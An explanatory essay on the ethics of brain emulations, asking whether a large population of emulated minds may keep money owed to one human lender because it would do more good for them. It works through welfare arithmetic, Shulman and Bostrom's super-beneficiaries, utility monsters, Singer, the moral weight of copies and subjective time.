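# Should the welfare of emulated minds come before what is owed to a living human?

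## Brain emulations and the debt to one human

A brain emulation, also called an em or an upload, is software that copies the structure of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has yet built one of a human, but economists and philosophers have written about them for more than thirty years because they would be hard to fit into ordinary moral thinking. If the copying works, an emulation is plausibly a person, yet a technician could duplicate it like a file and keep it running for the price of some computer time.

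Suppose a large population of emulations owes a sum to one living human, and the same sum would do far more good if the emulations spent it on themselves. May they keep it? The argument that they may rests on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up when a resource is used in a particular way. There are four main objections to this argument. Small gains to many may not together outweigh one person's strong claim. Emulations may not matter morally at all. A better use for the money may do nothing to cancel the debt. And people may be entitled to favour their own.

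### What an emulation is

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target for the same inputs, by whatever means, while an emulation does so by running the same internal causal process, down to a chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can write in the diarist's style and repeat her opinions, but its answer to a question about a childhood memory she never wrote down will most likely be a plausible invention. An emulation of her brain would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

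The economist Robin Hanson described how to emulate a brain in an io9 interview, *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* Scientists would scan one brain at high spatial and chemical resolution, model how each type of brain cell changes state and produces outgoing signals in response to incoming ones, and join the cell models together according to the scan. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program. An emulation therefore needs good models of the parts, but no theory of how thinking works. The detail it requires costs money, and Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, expect a market in which richer customers get more faithful versions. They also think an emulated individual would potentially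 have a claim to human rights.

Whoever has an emulation's files and some spare hardware can make a second one. The two minds are identical at first, with the same memories and skills, but diverge as their experiences differ. The copy needs no childhood or schooling. An emulation's speed depends on how much hardware it gets. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that running costs rise roughly in proportion to speed, across a range of at least a million-fold above and below the human rate. An emulation at a thousand times human speed would live through a year in just under nine hours. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Hanson's book gives an example of how cheaply an emulation could run at low speed. If a year at normal speed costs 100 dollars, an emulation with 10 dollars in savings at one per cent interest can run at a thousandth of that speed forever, experiencing about one week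 every twenty years.

Today's technology is far from emulating a human brain. In 2026, researchers have wiring maps of only very small brains. A map of the female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, came out in 2024, and one of the male's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000, followed in September 2026, as Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports. A group at Berkeley turned the first map into a working model that traces the taste of sugar through to the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. But the map showed only which neurons connect and at how many points. The Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), notes that everything else in the model is either another model's prediction or a single value for the whole brain. The start-up Eon Systems announced in March 2026 that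 it had uploaded a fly. Mineault (2026) reviewed later virtual flies in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that nobody has uploaded one. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a human-scale simulation run in 2024 at Fudan University in China, with 86 billion simplified neurons at 1/120 of natural speed. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell. The same essay forecasts a human emulation within the next few decades, as does the Allen Institute, an American centre for brain research. Both forecasts draw on the work behind the 2025 report, so they are weaker evidence than two independent forecasts would be. Costs are falling fast, though. A 2023 estimate for mapping a mouse brain was billions of dollars and up to 17 years, and the essay's estimate is now 100 million dollars and about five years.

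### The world Hanson described

Hanson's 1994 argument begins with one upload, a contract lawyer who does not care whether more copies of her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. She will agree if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether a lawyer's wages cover some minimum standard. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can start life in debt and work off a loan for the price of its brain and body. Copying continues as long as it is profitable, and each new lawyer lowers wages a little further. This requires only a handful of willing uploads, and copies of the one who will accept the least could end up filling a large part of the profession.

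In the io9 interview Hanson gives the level at which wages settle as a sum:

wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + the extra pay needed to get two productive ems to compete for the job

The middle term, the cost of training, becomes very small when there are many copies. A training bill of a million dollars, shared among a million copies, comes to a dollar each. In Hanson's scenario in *The Age of Em*, almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities. That cost is an em's subsistence level, the income it needs to keep running. Poverty for ems mostly means a lack of leisure. They need not go hungry or fall ill, and a splendid virtual house costs almost nothing compared with running the mind that lives in it.

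Humans cannot live on such wages, so they live on what they own. Hanson thought in 1994 that most humans would grow richer without working if most of them held shares in firms that lend to uploads, and if a large enough part of upload wages kept going to repay those loans. In his later book, he compares these humans to today's retirees and expects their total wealth to grow fast while their share of the world's wealth shrinks. The economist Bryan Caplan, who criticized the book in Econlib in 2016, describes the same people as rentiers who contribute nothing to the economy and hold most of its wealth while ems vastly outnumber them. The two descriptions can both be true if humans start with nearly all the wealth and their share falls slowly. In either case, a great many poor minds pay a few rich ones, and loan repayments provide much of the humans' income.

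One of Hanson's assumptions now looks doubtful. In both texts, emulations arrive while other kinds of artificial intelligence are still far from human ability, but AI has since advanced much faster than emulation. In an economy full of cheap and capable AI, there might be little work for emulations at any wage. The moral question still arises as long as emulations exist, cost little to run, and owe somebody money.

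### The repayment case

The repayment case imagines a single loan in Hanson's world, using invented round numbers. One million emulations each live on a subsistence income of 10 dollars a year. They owe a human lender 10 million dollars for the loan that paid for their first hardware. The terms were fair, and repayment is now due. The emulations have the 10 million in addition to their subsistence income, so none of them would stop running if they repaid it. They owe the debt jointly, as in Hanson's proposal to lend to a family of copies as a whole.

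If they keep the money and split it equally, each gets 10 dollars, the amount it lives on in a year. On Hanson's assumption about speed and cost, the extra money would let each run at double speed for a year, or at normal speed for a second year.

There are two versions of the lender's situation. In the comfortable version, she already has 40,000 dollars a year. Repaying her ten million dollars would let her spend another 200,000 a year for 50 years, ignoring interest, for a total of 240,000 a year. In the destitute version, she has nothing else and dies without repayment.

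The destitute version describes an ordinary misfortune in the world it comes from. Human labour earns nothing there, and Hanson told io9 that humans without other assets "may or may not get charity". He advises anyone who expects to see such a world to diversify. A woman who put all her savings into one loan did not diversify, and her life now depends on a single borrower.

An argument for keeping the money is much easier to defend in the comfortable version, where the most she loses is a richer style of life. Anyone who applies it to the destitute version has to accept that a million emulations may each take 10 dollars' worth of computing even though she dies as a result. Most of the disagreement about adding up small gains is over whether the argument can be extended from the first version to the second.

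A loan is the cleanest claim a human could have on emulations, since it comes with a promise, a sum and a date. Looser ones are easy to imagine:

- She may hold shares in the firm that runs them. Then she has a claim on whatever profit there is, but nobody promised her a figure.
- They may owe her for the use of a brain scan. In *The Age of Em* the first scans destroy the brain, so the person would have to settle the price beforehand, and the creditor might well be an heir.
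- Copies may have put her out of work. Hanson would rather see governments tax uploads and compensate the losers than ban uploading. Here the emulations promised nothing, and her claim rests on her loss and on a political decision.

These differences matter most to the objection that debts must be honored regardless of consequences. Someone who objects because promises are binding has a strong reason to side with the lender, a weaker one to side with the shareholder, and perhaps none to side with the displaced worker, whose claim would need a different argument.

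### Terms and sources of the dispute

Both choices have an opportunity cost. If the emulations pay, they lose the good that 10 million dollars would have done them. If they keep the money, the lender loses 200,000 dollars a year, or her life. According to the argument for keeping it, they should choose the smaller loss of welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the one who lives it.

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that others owe it consideration. Torturing a dog wrongs the dog itself, while smashing a car wrongs its owner. If emulations are like the car, the money they keep benefits nobody, and it makes no difference whether there are a million of them or a trillion. Hanson conceded in 1994 that some people would doubt whether an upload feels anything, but pointed out that it must act as if it did, since it acts like the original. Caplan, one of the doubters,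 asks in Econlib why mere simulations would be conscious.

Partiality is giving extra weight to the interests of those one has a special connection with, as parents do with their children. A human judge might favour the lender out of partiality towards a fellow human. The emulations can also appeal to partiality, and if they are all copies of one person, their connection to one another is closer than any family's.

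No single text appears to argue the whole repayment case, which draws on several literatures. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could benefit far more than humans from each unit of resources, and that most reasonable moral views, including non-utilitarian ones, must take this into account to some degree. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, surveys what the makers and users of emulations should worry about, beginning with emulated animals, whose moral status he regards as uncertain. The economics comes from Hanson, whose post *Em Redistribution* on the blog Overcoming Bias comes close to the subject but only forecasts who would share with whom. He expects each clan, the set of all copies of one original human, to deal mostly with its own inequality. The arguments about promises, adding up claims and favouring one's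 own come from moral philosophy unrelated to computers.

The closest Hanson's own work comes to the repayment case is a 1994 footnote about his proposal to tax uploads for the benefit of humans who lose out. Hanson remarks that if one counts each copy separately, the tax falls on the poor and the proceeds go to the relatively rich.

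## The opportunity-cost argument, step by step

The argument for keeping the money has four premises.

1. Welfare counts equally whoever has it. A good year is worth as much in an emulation as in a human.
2. Welfare adds up across individuals, and a larger total is better than a smaller one.
3. The 10 million dollars would buy more welfare among the emulations than it would buy the lender.
4. Nothing else about the choice outweighs that difference in welfare.

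If all four premises hold, the emulations should keep the money, and it would be wrong for them to repay it, however much they wanted to be honest borrowers.

Each of the main objections denies a particular premise. People who think we may favour our own deny that welfare counts equally, as do people who grant that emulations feel something but give them a lower moral status. A sceptic like Caplan, who doubts that emulations are conscious, can accept equal counting and reject premise 3, since money cannot improve the welfare of a being that has none. Premise 3 also fails if population growth uses up the windfall, or if a default deters future lenders and leaves everybody poorer. Philosophers who think that small gains to many cannot outweigh one grave loss reject the adding up in premise 2. Only premise 4 involves the debt, so anyone who thinks that a promise binds regardless of the sums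 has to object there.

### How much welfare the money buys

A common way to convert income into a measure of welfare is to take its natural logarithm (ln). If a being's welfare in a year is the logarithm of its income, raising that income from *a* to *b* adds ln(*b* ÷ *a*). The gain depends only on the ratio between the two incomes, so going from 10 dollars to 20 adds as much as going from 40,000 to 80,000. An extra dollar therefore adds less welfare the more one already has.

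In the comfortable version of the repayment case, keeping the money doubles each emulation's income for one year, while repayment multiplies the lender's income by six for 50 years.

Emulations: 1,000,000 × ln 2 ≈ 693,000 units

Lender: 50 × ln 6 ≈ 90 units

The emulations gain about 7,700 times as much.

Surveys of humans fit a logarithmic curve fairly well. *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) used Gallup polls from more than 150 countries, in which people rated their lives from 0 to 10. Doubling a person's income, other things equal, raised the rating by about 0.3 points. *The Marginal Utility of Income*, which draws on six older happiness surveys, finds a slightly steeper curve. When income rises by 1 per cent, the value of a further dollar falls by between 1.19 and 1.34 per cent, compared with exactly 1 per cent on a logarithmic curve. With a figure of 1.25,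 the ratio in the repayment case rises from 7,700 to about 70,000. That larger number deserves little trust, because on any of these curves except the logarithm, the ratio depends on how many dollars each party has. A human would starve on 10 dollars a year, and the formula treats an emulation with that income the same way.

The figure of 7,700 may also be too high, because the 0.3 points describe one person getting richer than others, whereas the emulations would all get richer together. Oparina and colleagues report that in rich countries, national income has no significant effect on wellbeing once they allow for health and social support. In poor countries, it raises wellbeing with or without that adjustment. Emulations on a subsistence income are also poor, but Hanson's emulations are never hungry or ill, so it is hard to say how much welfare they would get from a windfall that reached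 everybody. Even if this removed nine-tenths of the gain, the ratio would still be 770 to 1.

The logarithm describes how one being's welfare changes with its own income. Comparing the two totals requires the further assumption that a unit of welfare is worth the same in the emulations and the lender. Hammitt, in *Judging social priority and the marginal utility of income among individuals*, points out that economists have no objective method for comparing wellbeing even between two humans, and that every way of estimating the value of income to different people rests on strong assumptions.

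Comparisons are easier with emulations than with most artificial minds. One commenter on *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if comparisons within a single brain make sense, so do comparisons between two identical brains. One might then extend them to brains that differ, through a series of small changes. A faithful copy of a human brain starts out close to the identical case. The assumption can also be badly wrong without changing the result, because a unit would have to be worth 7,700 times as much in the lender as in an emulation for the totals to be equal.

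The logarithm can't be used in the destitute version because it is undefined at an income of zero. The ten-point scale from the polls is a rough substitute. Suppose death counts as zero and each of the lender's 50 years would be a perfect ten. Repayment then gives her 500 points, while a million emulations that each gain 0.3 points for a year gain 300,000 in total. By this measure, keeping the money does 600 times as much good, even though she dies. Most people who reject that conclusion will want to deny the earlier premise that welfare can be added up.

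### Which minds are cheap to benefit

Shulman and Bostrom give premise 3 much broader support than one invented loan can. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, they define a super-beneficiary as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they list nine ways digital minds might become one. Three are open to a plain emulation, an unaltered copy of a brain. The other six depend wholly or mostly on redesigning the mind.

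| Route | How it works | Open to a plain emulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity (copying) | New minds appear as fast as hardware does | Yes |
| Cost of living | Hardware and virtual goods cost less than food and housing | Yes |
| Subjective speed | Faster hardware fits more experienced time into a calendar year | Yes |
| Hedonic skew | The mind spends more of its time in pleasure | No |
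| Hedonic range | Pleasures exceed anything a human brain can produce | No |
| Inexpensive preferences | The mind wants things that are trivially easy to provide | No |
| Preference strength | The mind wants things more strongly than a human can | No |
| Objective goods and flourishing | A life holds more knowledge, achievement or friendship than a human's | In part, since speed gives more time for them |
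| Mind scale | Much smaller or larger minds yield more welfare for their cost | No |

An emulation of an unaltered human brain inherits that brain's limits. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures because a few moments in a fire can destroy an animal's whole future, while no single meal matters nearly as much. An engineer designing a mind from scratch could make its pleasures as strong as the worst pains, but an unaltered emulation would keep this imbalance and still get bored.

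Experts are sceptical about digital minds with vastly more than a human's capacity for welfare. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people working on digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related subjects. They asked what share of all digital minds' welfare would belong to those with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for it, ten years after the first digital mind. The median answer was 7.5 per cent and the most common was zero. Some respondents doubted that "1,000 times a human's" capacity meant anything. This scepticism hardly affects the repayment case, which works even if an emulation has only a human's capacity for welfare, as long as it is cheap to run.

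The argument from lower running costs also relies least on any particular theory of what makes a life go well. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, that would be a powerful reason to favour the digital minds when energy was scarce. The same energy would support 120 months of life instead of one. The example is hypothetical, and *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to sustain than humans, beyond the falling price of hardware.

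The same critique objects to including copying on the list, because being numerous does not make anyone better at turning money into welfare. A billion digital minds might produce most of the world's welfare while each gained no more from a dollar than a human does. This is right as a point about definitions, but the number of emulations matters a great deal in the repayment case. Suppose an emulation's subsistence cost 1,000 dollars a year instead of 10. A 10-dollar share would then raise its income by only one per cent, and the total gain would drop from 693,000 units to about 10,000, which is still 110 times the lender's. The argument would therefore hold even if emulations were a hundred times as expensive as in the example, provided a million of them still shared the money.

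A single digital mind can put a lot of money to good use by running faster. Humans get diminishing returns from money, but Shulman and Bostrom expect a digital mind's gains from extra speed to stay roughly proportional to the money spent, at least at low speeds. If the emulations in the repayment case spend their shares this way, the logarithm probably undercounts their gains, since each emulation buys a whole extra year of experience. The beneficiaries also already exist, which matters on a person-affecting view, where an outcome is better only if it is better for someone who exists, or will exist whatever anybody chooses.

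### Cheap to benefit, or badly off?

Shulman and Bostrom chose the term "super-beneficiary" to replace the more pejorative "utility monster". The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced utility monsters in 1974 as imaginary beings who gain far more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it. He used them to argue against utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the greatest total welfare, because a utilitarian would apparently have to sacrifice everybody to the monster. Derek Parfit replied that nobody can really imagine such a creature, because its life would have to be millions of times better than that of anyone we know. He added that a vast population of people with very modest lives could play the same part, and that we can imagine such a population. A million emulations living on 10 dollars a year are a smaller version of it.

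Ponthiere (2024), in *Are long-lived persons utility monsters?*, thinks Parfit's first reply misses the point, because a utility monster is defined by how much its welfare rises with each extra unit of resources, whatever its overall level of welfare. Ponthiere imagines two people dividing a cake. One gains much more welfare from each additional slice, so total welfare is greatest when that person gets nearly all of the cake. If this person's welfare were lower by a fixed amount at every size of slice, so that they were always the worse off of the two, the same division would still maximize total welfare. Ponthiere extends the idea to a "collective utility monster", a group to which utilitarianism would give almost everything.

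A utilitarian can therefore decide the repayment case without asking how happy the emulations are. Prioritarians also need to know how well off each party already is, because they hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Income is a poor guide to this. An emulation on 10 dollars may be living well if, as Hanson expects, its poverty is mostly a lack of leisure. When he argued this in the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's page about a book by Bostrom, another participant replied that freedom from hunger and sickness adds only a limited amount to a life. According to the page's summary of Bostrom's chapter, which is more cautious than Hanson, it is not obvious that emulations would be happy working all the time.

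Suppose Hanson is right and the emulations are content, while the comfortable lender is lonely and depressed. A prioritarian might then count each unit of welfare for her as heavily as ten units for them. The ratio falls from 7,700 to 770, and the emulations still keep the money. If they are the unhappy ones, the case for keeping it is stronger than on the utilitarian view. In the destitute version, the lender is plausibly the worst off, but on the generous scoring above, her welfare would need 600 times the weight of theirs to justify repaying her. A prioritarian can give it that much weight, but one who gives it less will let her die, because prioritarians add up benefits as utilitarians do, after weighting them.

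Chappell argues in *Negative Utility Monsters* that prioritarian feelings explain much of the force of Nozick's example. He imagines instead a monster that starts out in constant agony, and asks who should receive resources that nobody owns yet. The resources that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this monster a year of torture. Giving the monster everything now seems plausible, even though it is one individual against the rest of the world. On this account, people recoil from Nozick's monster largely because they picture a creature that is already doing fine. Hanson's emulations would provoke some of the same reaction if they are also doing fine.

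Chappell made the resources unowned to keep worries about rights out of his example. He finds the utilitarian answer much less obvious when the being takes what others already hold, though he still defends it. The 10 million dollars don't fit either case well, because the emulations hold the money but the lender has the claim to it. Each side can therefore accuse the other of taking something.

In practice, people also give less weight than the argument does to how cheaply someone can be supported. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that many welfare states pay disabled people benefits that others do not get, and that few people call this unfair. If expensive needs can justify a larger share, a human's claim need not be weaker because she costs far more to keep alive than an emulation. This helps the destitute lender, who needs the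 money to live, but does little for the comfortable one, whose 40,000 dollars a year already covers her needs.

### How far the reasoning reaches

The welfare calculation doesn't depend on whether the lender made a loan, so the same reasoning applies to the rest of her money. Once the emulations have kept the 10 million, each has 20 dollars for the year. A further dollar is worth 1/20 of a unit to one of them and 1/40,000 to her, which is 2,000 times less. By premises 1 to 3, they should take her savings as well, if they can. Shulman and Bostrom accept that simple utilitarianism leads to this conclusion. Once super-beneficiaries exist, and assuming everyone complies, it would require giving them all resources and letting humanity perish unless humans were still useful. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* contrasts this with theories based on duties and rights, many of which treat giving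 away one's own possessions as admirable but optional, and redistributing other people's as forbidden.

The same argument also threatens the emulations' claim to the money. Imagine a second population of ten million emulations with a more efficient design, who live on one dollar a year. Split among them, the money would double ten million incomes and produce ten times as much welfare. The borrowers would then have no more right to it than the lender has. Shulman and Bostrom's remarks on the size of minds suggest that some better use of the money is likely to turn up. If welfare rises more slowly than cost as minds get bigger, the best investment is a vast number of tiny minds. If it rises faster, the best investment is a few giant ones. It would be something of a coincidence if human-sized minds, such as plain emulations, were the best investment.

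The argument for keeping the money is therefore an argument for sending it wherever it does the most good. Emulations who use this argument against the lender, then spend the money on themselves when it could do more good elsewhere, do not believe their own premises. They could reply that the money is theirs, or that they may look after their own first, but the lender can make both replies too.

The argument also works without emulations. A million humans who lived on 1,000 dollars a year and owed the lender the same sum would come out ahead by 110 to 1, just like the expensive emulations above. This makes the argument similar to a familiar one about the distant poor, which Singer (1972) made in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, written during a refugee crisis in East Bengal. Singer held that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought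 to do it. Someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. He thought it made no difference if the child was ten thousand miles away or if many other people could also help. Singer also gave a weaker version, which requires us to prevent very bad things when we can do so without giving up anything morally significant. He thought that even this would transform how rich people live.

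Many readers have found Singer's principle too demanding. In its strong version, people should keep giving until a further gift would cause them and their dependants as much suffering as it relieved, which would leave them living much like refugees. Singer accepted this and thought it counted more against our ordinary standards than against the principle. The repayment case is harsher. A refugee and a donor need roughly the same things, so the donor can stop giving at a level where both survive. But if welfare is logarithmic in income, total welfare keeps rising until the lender's income falls to the same level as everybody else's, about 20 dollars a year, and a human would die long before it fell that far.

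Even so, Singer's principle supports the emulations less than it seems to. It is about preventing bad things, such as starvation, and nothing very bad happens to the emulations if they pay. They keep running and miss out only on some extra time or leisure. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* similarly suggests that our duties to super-beneficiaries in general may be weaker because they would rarely face death or serious suffering without our help. In the destitute version, the lender faces death, and each emulation can help to prevent it by giving up 10 dollars. As Singer insists, the presence of a million others in the same position does not reduce what any one of them ought to do. To reach the opposite conclusion, the emulations would have to add up their small losses and show that the total is comparable to a death.

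Singer's principle also makes an exception for cases where preventing harm would mean doing "something that is wrong in itself". A person who believes that defaulting on a fair loan is wrong in itself can therefore accept the whole principle and still say that the emulations must pay. Singer would not let property rules settle every case, since he thought preventing the starvation of millions was at least as pressing as upholding them. But the emulations in this case are not starving, and by defaulting they would break a promise they made themselves.

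## Copies, speed and population growth

The ratio of 7,700 to 1 in the repayment case rests on the assumptions that the borrowers, a million emulations, are a million separate beneficiaries and that each ends up with 20 dollars instead of 10. Either assumption could be false. In Hanson's world, most emulations could be copies of a few people who work well and cheaply, so the million might all be copies of a hundred humans. Emulations with money to spare can also spend it on making more emulations, in which case nobody's income has to rise.

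### Whether duplicates count

Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, imagines 21-year-olds dying of a disease that has spared their brains, with just enough time left to scan them. A technician could then run N emulated lives, one for each of N patients, or run the life of a single patient, Alice, N times. All the lives would be equally good, and no emulation would affect the outside world or learn of the others. Alice's N lives would be identical, including every random event. Repeating Alice is cheaper because it takes one scan instead of N. If each life has value V, both options are worth N × V, so the cheaper one looks better.

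Kent, a physicist, describes two intuitions against this. Replication inferiority is the view that N runs of Alice's life are worth less than N different lives. Replication futility is the view that N runs are worth no more than one. One reason for the stronger view is that the universe already contains Alice's life, so running it again adds nothing, even for Alice. Kent would be happy to learn that he would get an extra year as an emulation, but hardly more grateful to learn that the same year would also run on other computers. He also thinks it somewhat unfair to give Alice N lives and everybody else none. But that objection is about whom to create, so it has less force in the repayment case, where the copies already exist.

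Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one. Part of his case is ethical. If copying a brain in severe pain added no further experience of pain, the copy's pain would be no reason not to make it. Torturing a person would also add no pain as long as an exact duplicate of the victim's brain state existed somewhere. In an infinite universe, which Bostrom considers quite likely, every possible human brain state would occur somewhere whatever anyone did. If duplicates added nothing, nobody could ever cause any pain or pleasure. This would apply to the lender as much as to the emulations. Repaying her would add nothing, because her comfortable retirement would already exist elsewhere.

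Bostrom's conclusion is about the number of experiences, and Kent points out that someone could accept that each run of Alice has its own experiences and still think the repeats don't matter morally. That is hard to believe about suffering, since torturing a second Alice is surely a further evil. It is easier to believe about pleasant lives, and the emulations in the repayment case are asking for extra time and leisure, not relief from pain.

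Bostrom imagines a mind running on a computer made of copper wires. An engineer slides a thin insulating sheet down the middle of every wire and component, leaving two computers that run the same mind. Bostrom thinks the experience doubles when the insulation goes in, because each half could then respond to different inputs independently. Kent thinks the difficulty of saying whether one circuit is a single instance or several makes it more plausible that separate runs share a single experience. If Bostrom is right, a population of emulations could double its moral claims by slicing its hardware in half, which is an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to decide what is owed by counting every duplicate.

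### A million copies of a hundred people

*3. Uploading*, an essay in an online series about AI and ethics, proposes a rule that would stop this kind of inflation. Each original human would get one vote, one set of rights and one unit of moral worth, which that person's copies would have to divide among themselves. If the million emulations are 10,000 copies each of a hundred people, their claims add up to those of a hundred people. Replication futility gives the same total if the copies are exact.

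| What one person's 10,000 copies count for | Total gain to the emulations | Ratio to the lender's 90 units |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people | 693,000 units | 7,700 to 1 |
| 100 people | 6,930 units | 77 to 1 |
| 1 person | 69 units | 0.77 to 1 |

The middle row uses an arbitrary version of replication inferiority, in which copies count for the square root of their number. The emulations still outweigh the lender by a wide margin. The lender would come first only if each copy counted for less than 1/7,700 of a person.

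The one-person rule brings the two sides roughly level. The lender is slightly ahead in the table, but if the emulations spread their money over 50 years, as she does, their total rises from 69 units to 99 and they are slightly ahead. With ten originals instead of a hundred, she would be well ahead. She is also ahead in the destitute version, where a hundred shares gain 30 points on the ten-point scale and her life is worth 500.

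A rule like this makes sense for votes. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests that if humans could duplicate themselves, they would change their constitutions so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most clones. The creator of the copies might have to share a single vote with them. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, also allow for limits on the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if these have the same moral status as similar minds. But such limits are meant to remove an incentive for copying, and they give no reason to think that a copy's pain matters less.

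*3. Uploading* defends its rule as the only one that fits the human sense of fairness. But under that rule, a human who survives her own scan also has to share her unit of moral worth with her uploads. Suppose the lender once sold a scan of her brain, and 9,999 copies of her are now at work. If they all shared equally, her death would matter one ten-thousandth as much as her neighbour's, and few people who like the rule for elections would accept that.

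Discounts for duplicates also weaken as the copies diverge. Kent's Alices stay identical only because they are deterministic and isolated from the world. Hanson's emulations do different jobs and talk to different people, so they differ from the first hour. Kent also applies the discount to near-copies, arguing that if two runs of Alice differ only in the shade of one pixel in her visual field, the second can hardly be worth a whole extra life. A year in a different job is a much bigger difference than a pixel, but nobody has a measure of how different two lives must be before both count in full.

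Kent recognizes that such a measure might imply that a group of existing humans who live much alike are worth less than a more varied group of the same size. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to say that any two humans, however similar, are different enough to count separately. Copies who have lived apart for decades could plausibly meet that standard too. The discount is therefore most convincing for recent copies and could come close to zero for old ones.

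### Subjective time

If the emulations spend their windfall on running twice as fast, whether they benefit depends on whether subjective time or calendar time matters.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describe an upload that runs a thousand times faster than a brain. It sees a dropped coffee mug fall slowly to the floor while it finishes the newspaper and sends a few emails. For such an upload, a four-year prison sentence could last millennia. Their Principle of Subjective Rate of Time holds that where the duration of an experience matters morally, its subjective duration is what counts. They offer no argument for the principle, but its appeal is easy to see, since the imprisoned upload would have thousands of years of thoughts, regrets and boredom and would take no comfort in learning that only four years had passed outside.

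If the principle is right, 0.3 points on the ten-point scale is far too low an estimate of each emulation's gain. If a year of an emulation's life is worth 5 points, where zero means that living is no better than not existing, a million emulations that double their speed for a year gain 5 million points. The comfortable lender gains about 39 points over her 50 years. The ratio of their gain to hers rises from 7,700 to about 129,000.

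Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, argues that subjective time does not matter in itself. He separates how long an experience feels from mere beliefs about how long it lasted, then asks what the feeling could consist in. One theory is that people who report time slowing down during a car crash felt this because their thoughts sped up relative to events around them. But a pain seems no worse merely because your thoughts are racing while you have it. Another theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like film, and that time feels slower when more frames fit into a second. Mogensen asks why the number of frames should matter, since a mind with continuous experience would have no frames but could still be in pain.

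He finds one way in which extra frames could make a pain worse. If there are unconscious gaps between frames, packing the frames more densely fills more of each second with pain. But this effect has a limit, because once the gaps are full, more speed adds no pain. If frames and gaps were equally long, the pain could at most double. The argument also implies that clock time matters, since the pain is worse only because it fills more of each second.

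Many people find a different argument convincing. In this thought experiment, tiny probes record everything that happens in the brain of a woman called Simone, from birth to death. After she dies, somebody replays the recording as a conscious simulation, first over several decades and then in under an hour. Each simulated Simone has exactly the same experiences and can't tell how fast she is running, so the two lives seem equally good. Mogensen replies that calling the lives indistinguishable requires matching up their moments. Matching them by the clock makes the lives very different, while matching them by subjective time assumes the answer. Allowing any matching at all would absurdly imply that one second of constant pain is as bad as two for a mind with too little memory to tell them apart.

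Mogensen admits that the intuition is hard to give up, and he does not claim to have shown that clock time is the right measure. His argument is about pleasant and unpleasant experiences, so people who value knowledge or achievement can still see a gain in running an emulation at double speed, whatever they think about felt time. It finishes two books in the time it would have taken to finish one.

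Measuring welfare by clock time would do little to help the lender anyway. If only clock time matters, 10 dollars could buy a thousand years of contentment at a thousandth of normal speed instead of one year at normal speed, assuming that slow pleasures are as intense as fast ones. Emulations would then be even cheaper to benefit than before, but by slowing them down instead of speeding them up.

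### When the money pays for more minds

Suppose instead that the emulations spend the windfall on copying themselves. Economists call a population Malthusian if it grows until income per head falls back to subsistence. A million emulations with 20 dollars each can become two million with 10 dollars each. For a year there are twice as many minds, all living at the same standard as before the windfall.

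Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, notes that individual digital minds are hard to count when people can clone or fork them, and that one alternative is to measure computation. By that measure, the windfall provides a million extra emulation-years of computing however the emulations use it, because running a million minds at double speed takes as much computation as running two million at normal speed. But running faster benefits minds that already exist, whereas adding minds benefits ones that would otherwise never have existed.

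On the total view, which ranks outcomes by their sum of welfare, this difference doesn't matter. If a year at subsistence is worth 5 points, the second million emulations add 5 million points, the same as doubling everybody's speed. The new lives could be far worse and still outweigh the lender's 39 points, since a year worth 0.00004 points for each new emulation would be enough. Saving her life in the destitute version is worth 500 points, which a million years worth just over 0.0005 points each would also outweigh.

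This is a small-scale version of what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If more total welfare is always better, then for any population of happy, fulfilled people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit found this hard to accept, and so do most people who hear it. In the repayment case, the conclusion is that the lender should die so that a million minds can each have one year that is barely better than nothing.

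Hanson would disagree with this picture of life at subsistence. He argued in 1994 that fast copying would let natural selection shape values again, so that most uploads would value life even when it was hard or short. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he asks critics to consider this world from the point of view of its typical residents, including what they enjoy and take pride in. If their lives are good, a world full of them is much less repugnant than the one Parfit described.

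The fact that emulations were selected for wanting to live is weak evidence that they live well. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. They also say we should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation. An emulation that values life even when life is hard might be such a mind.

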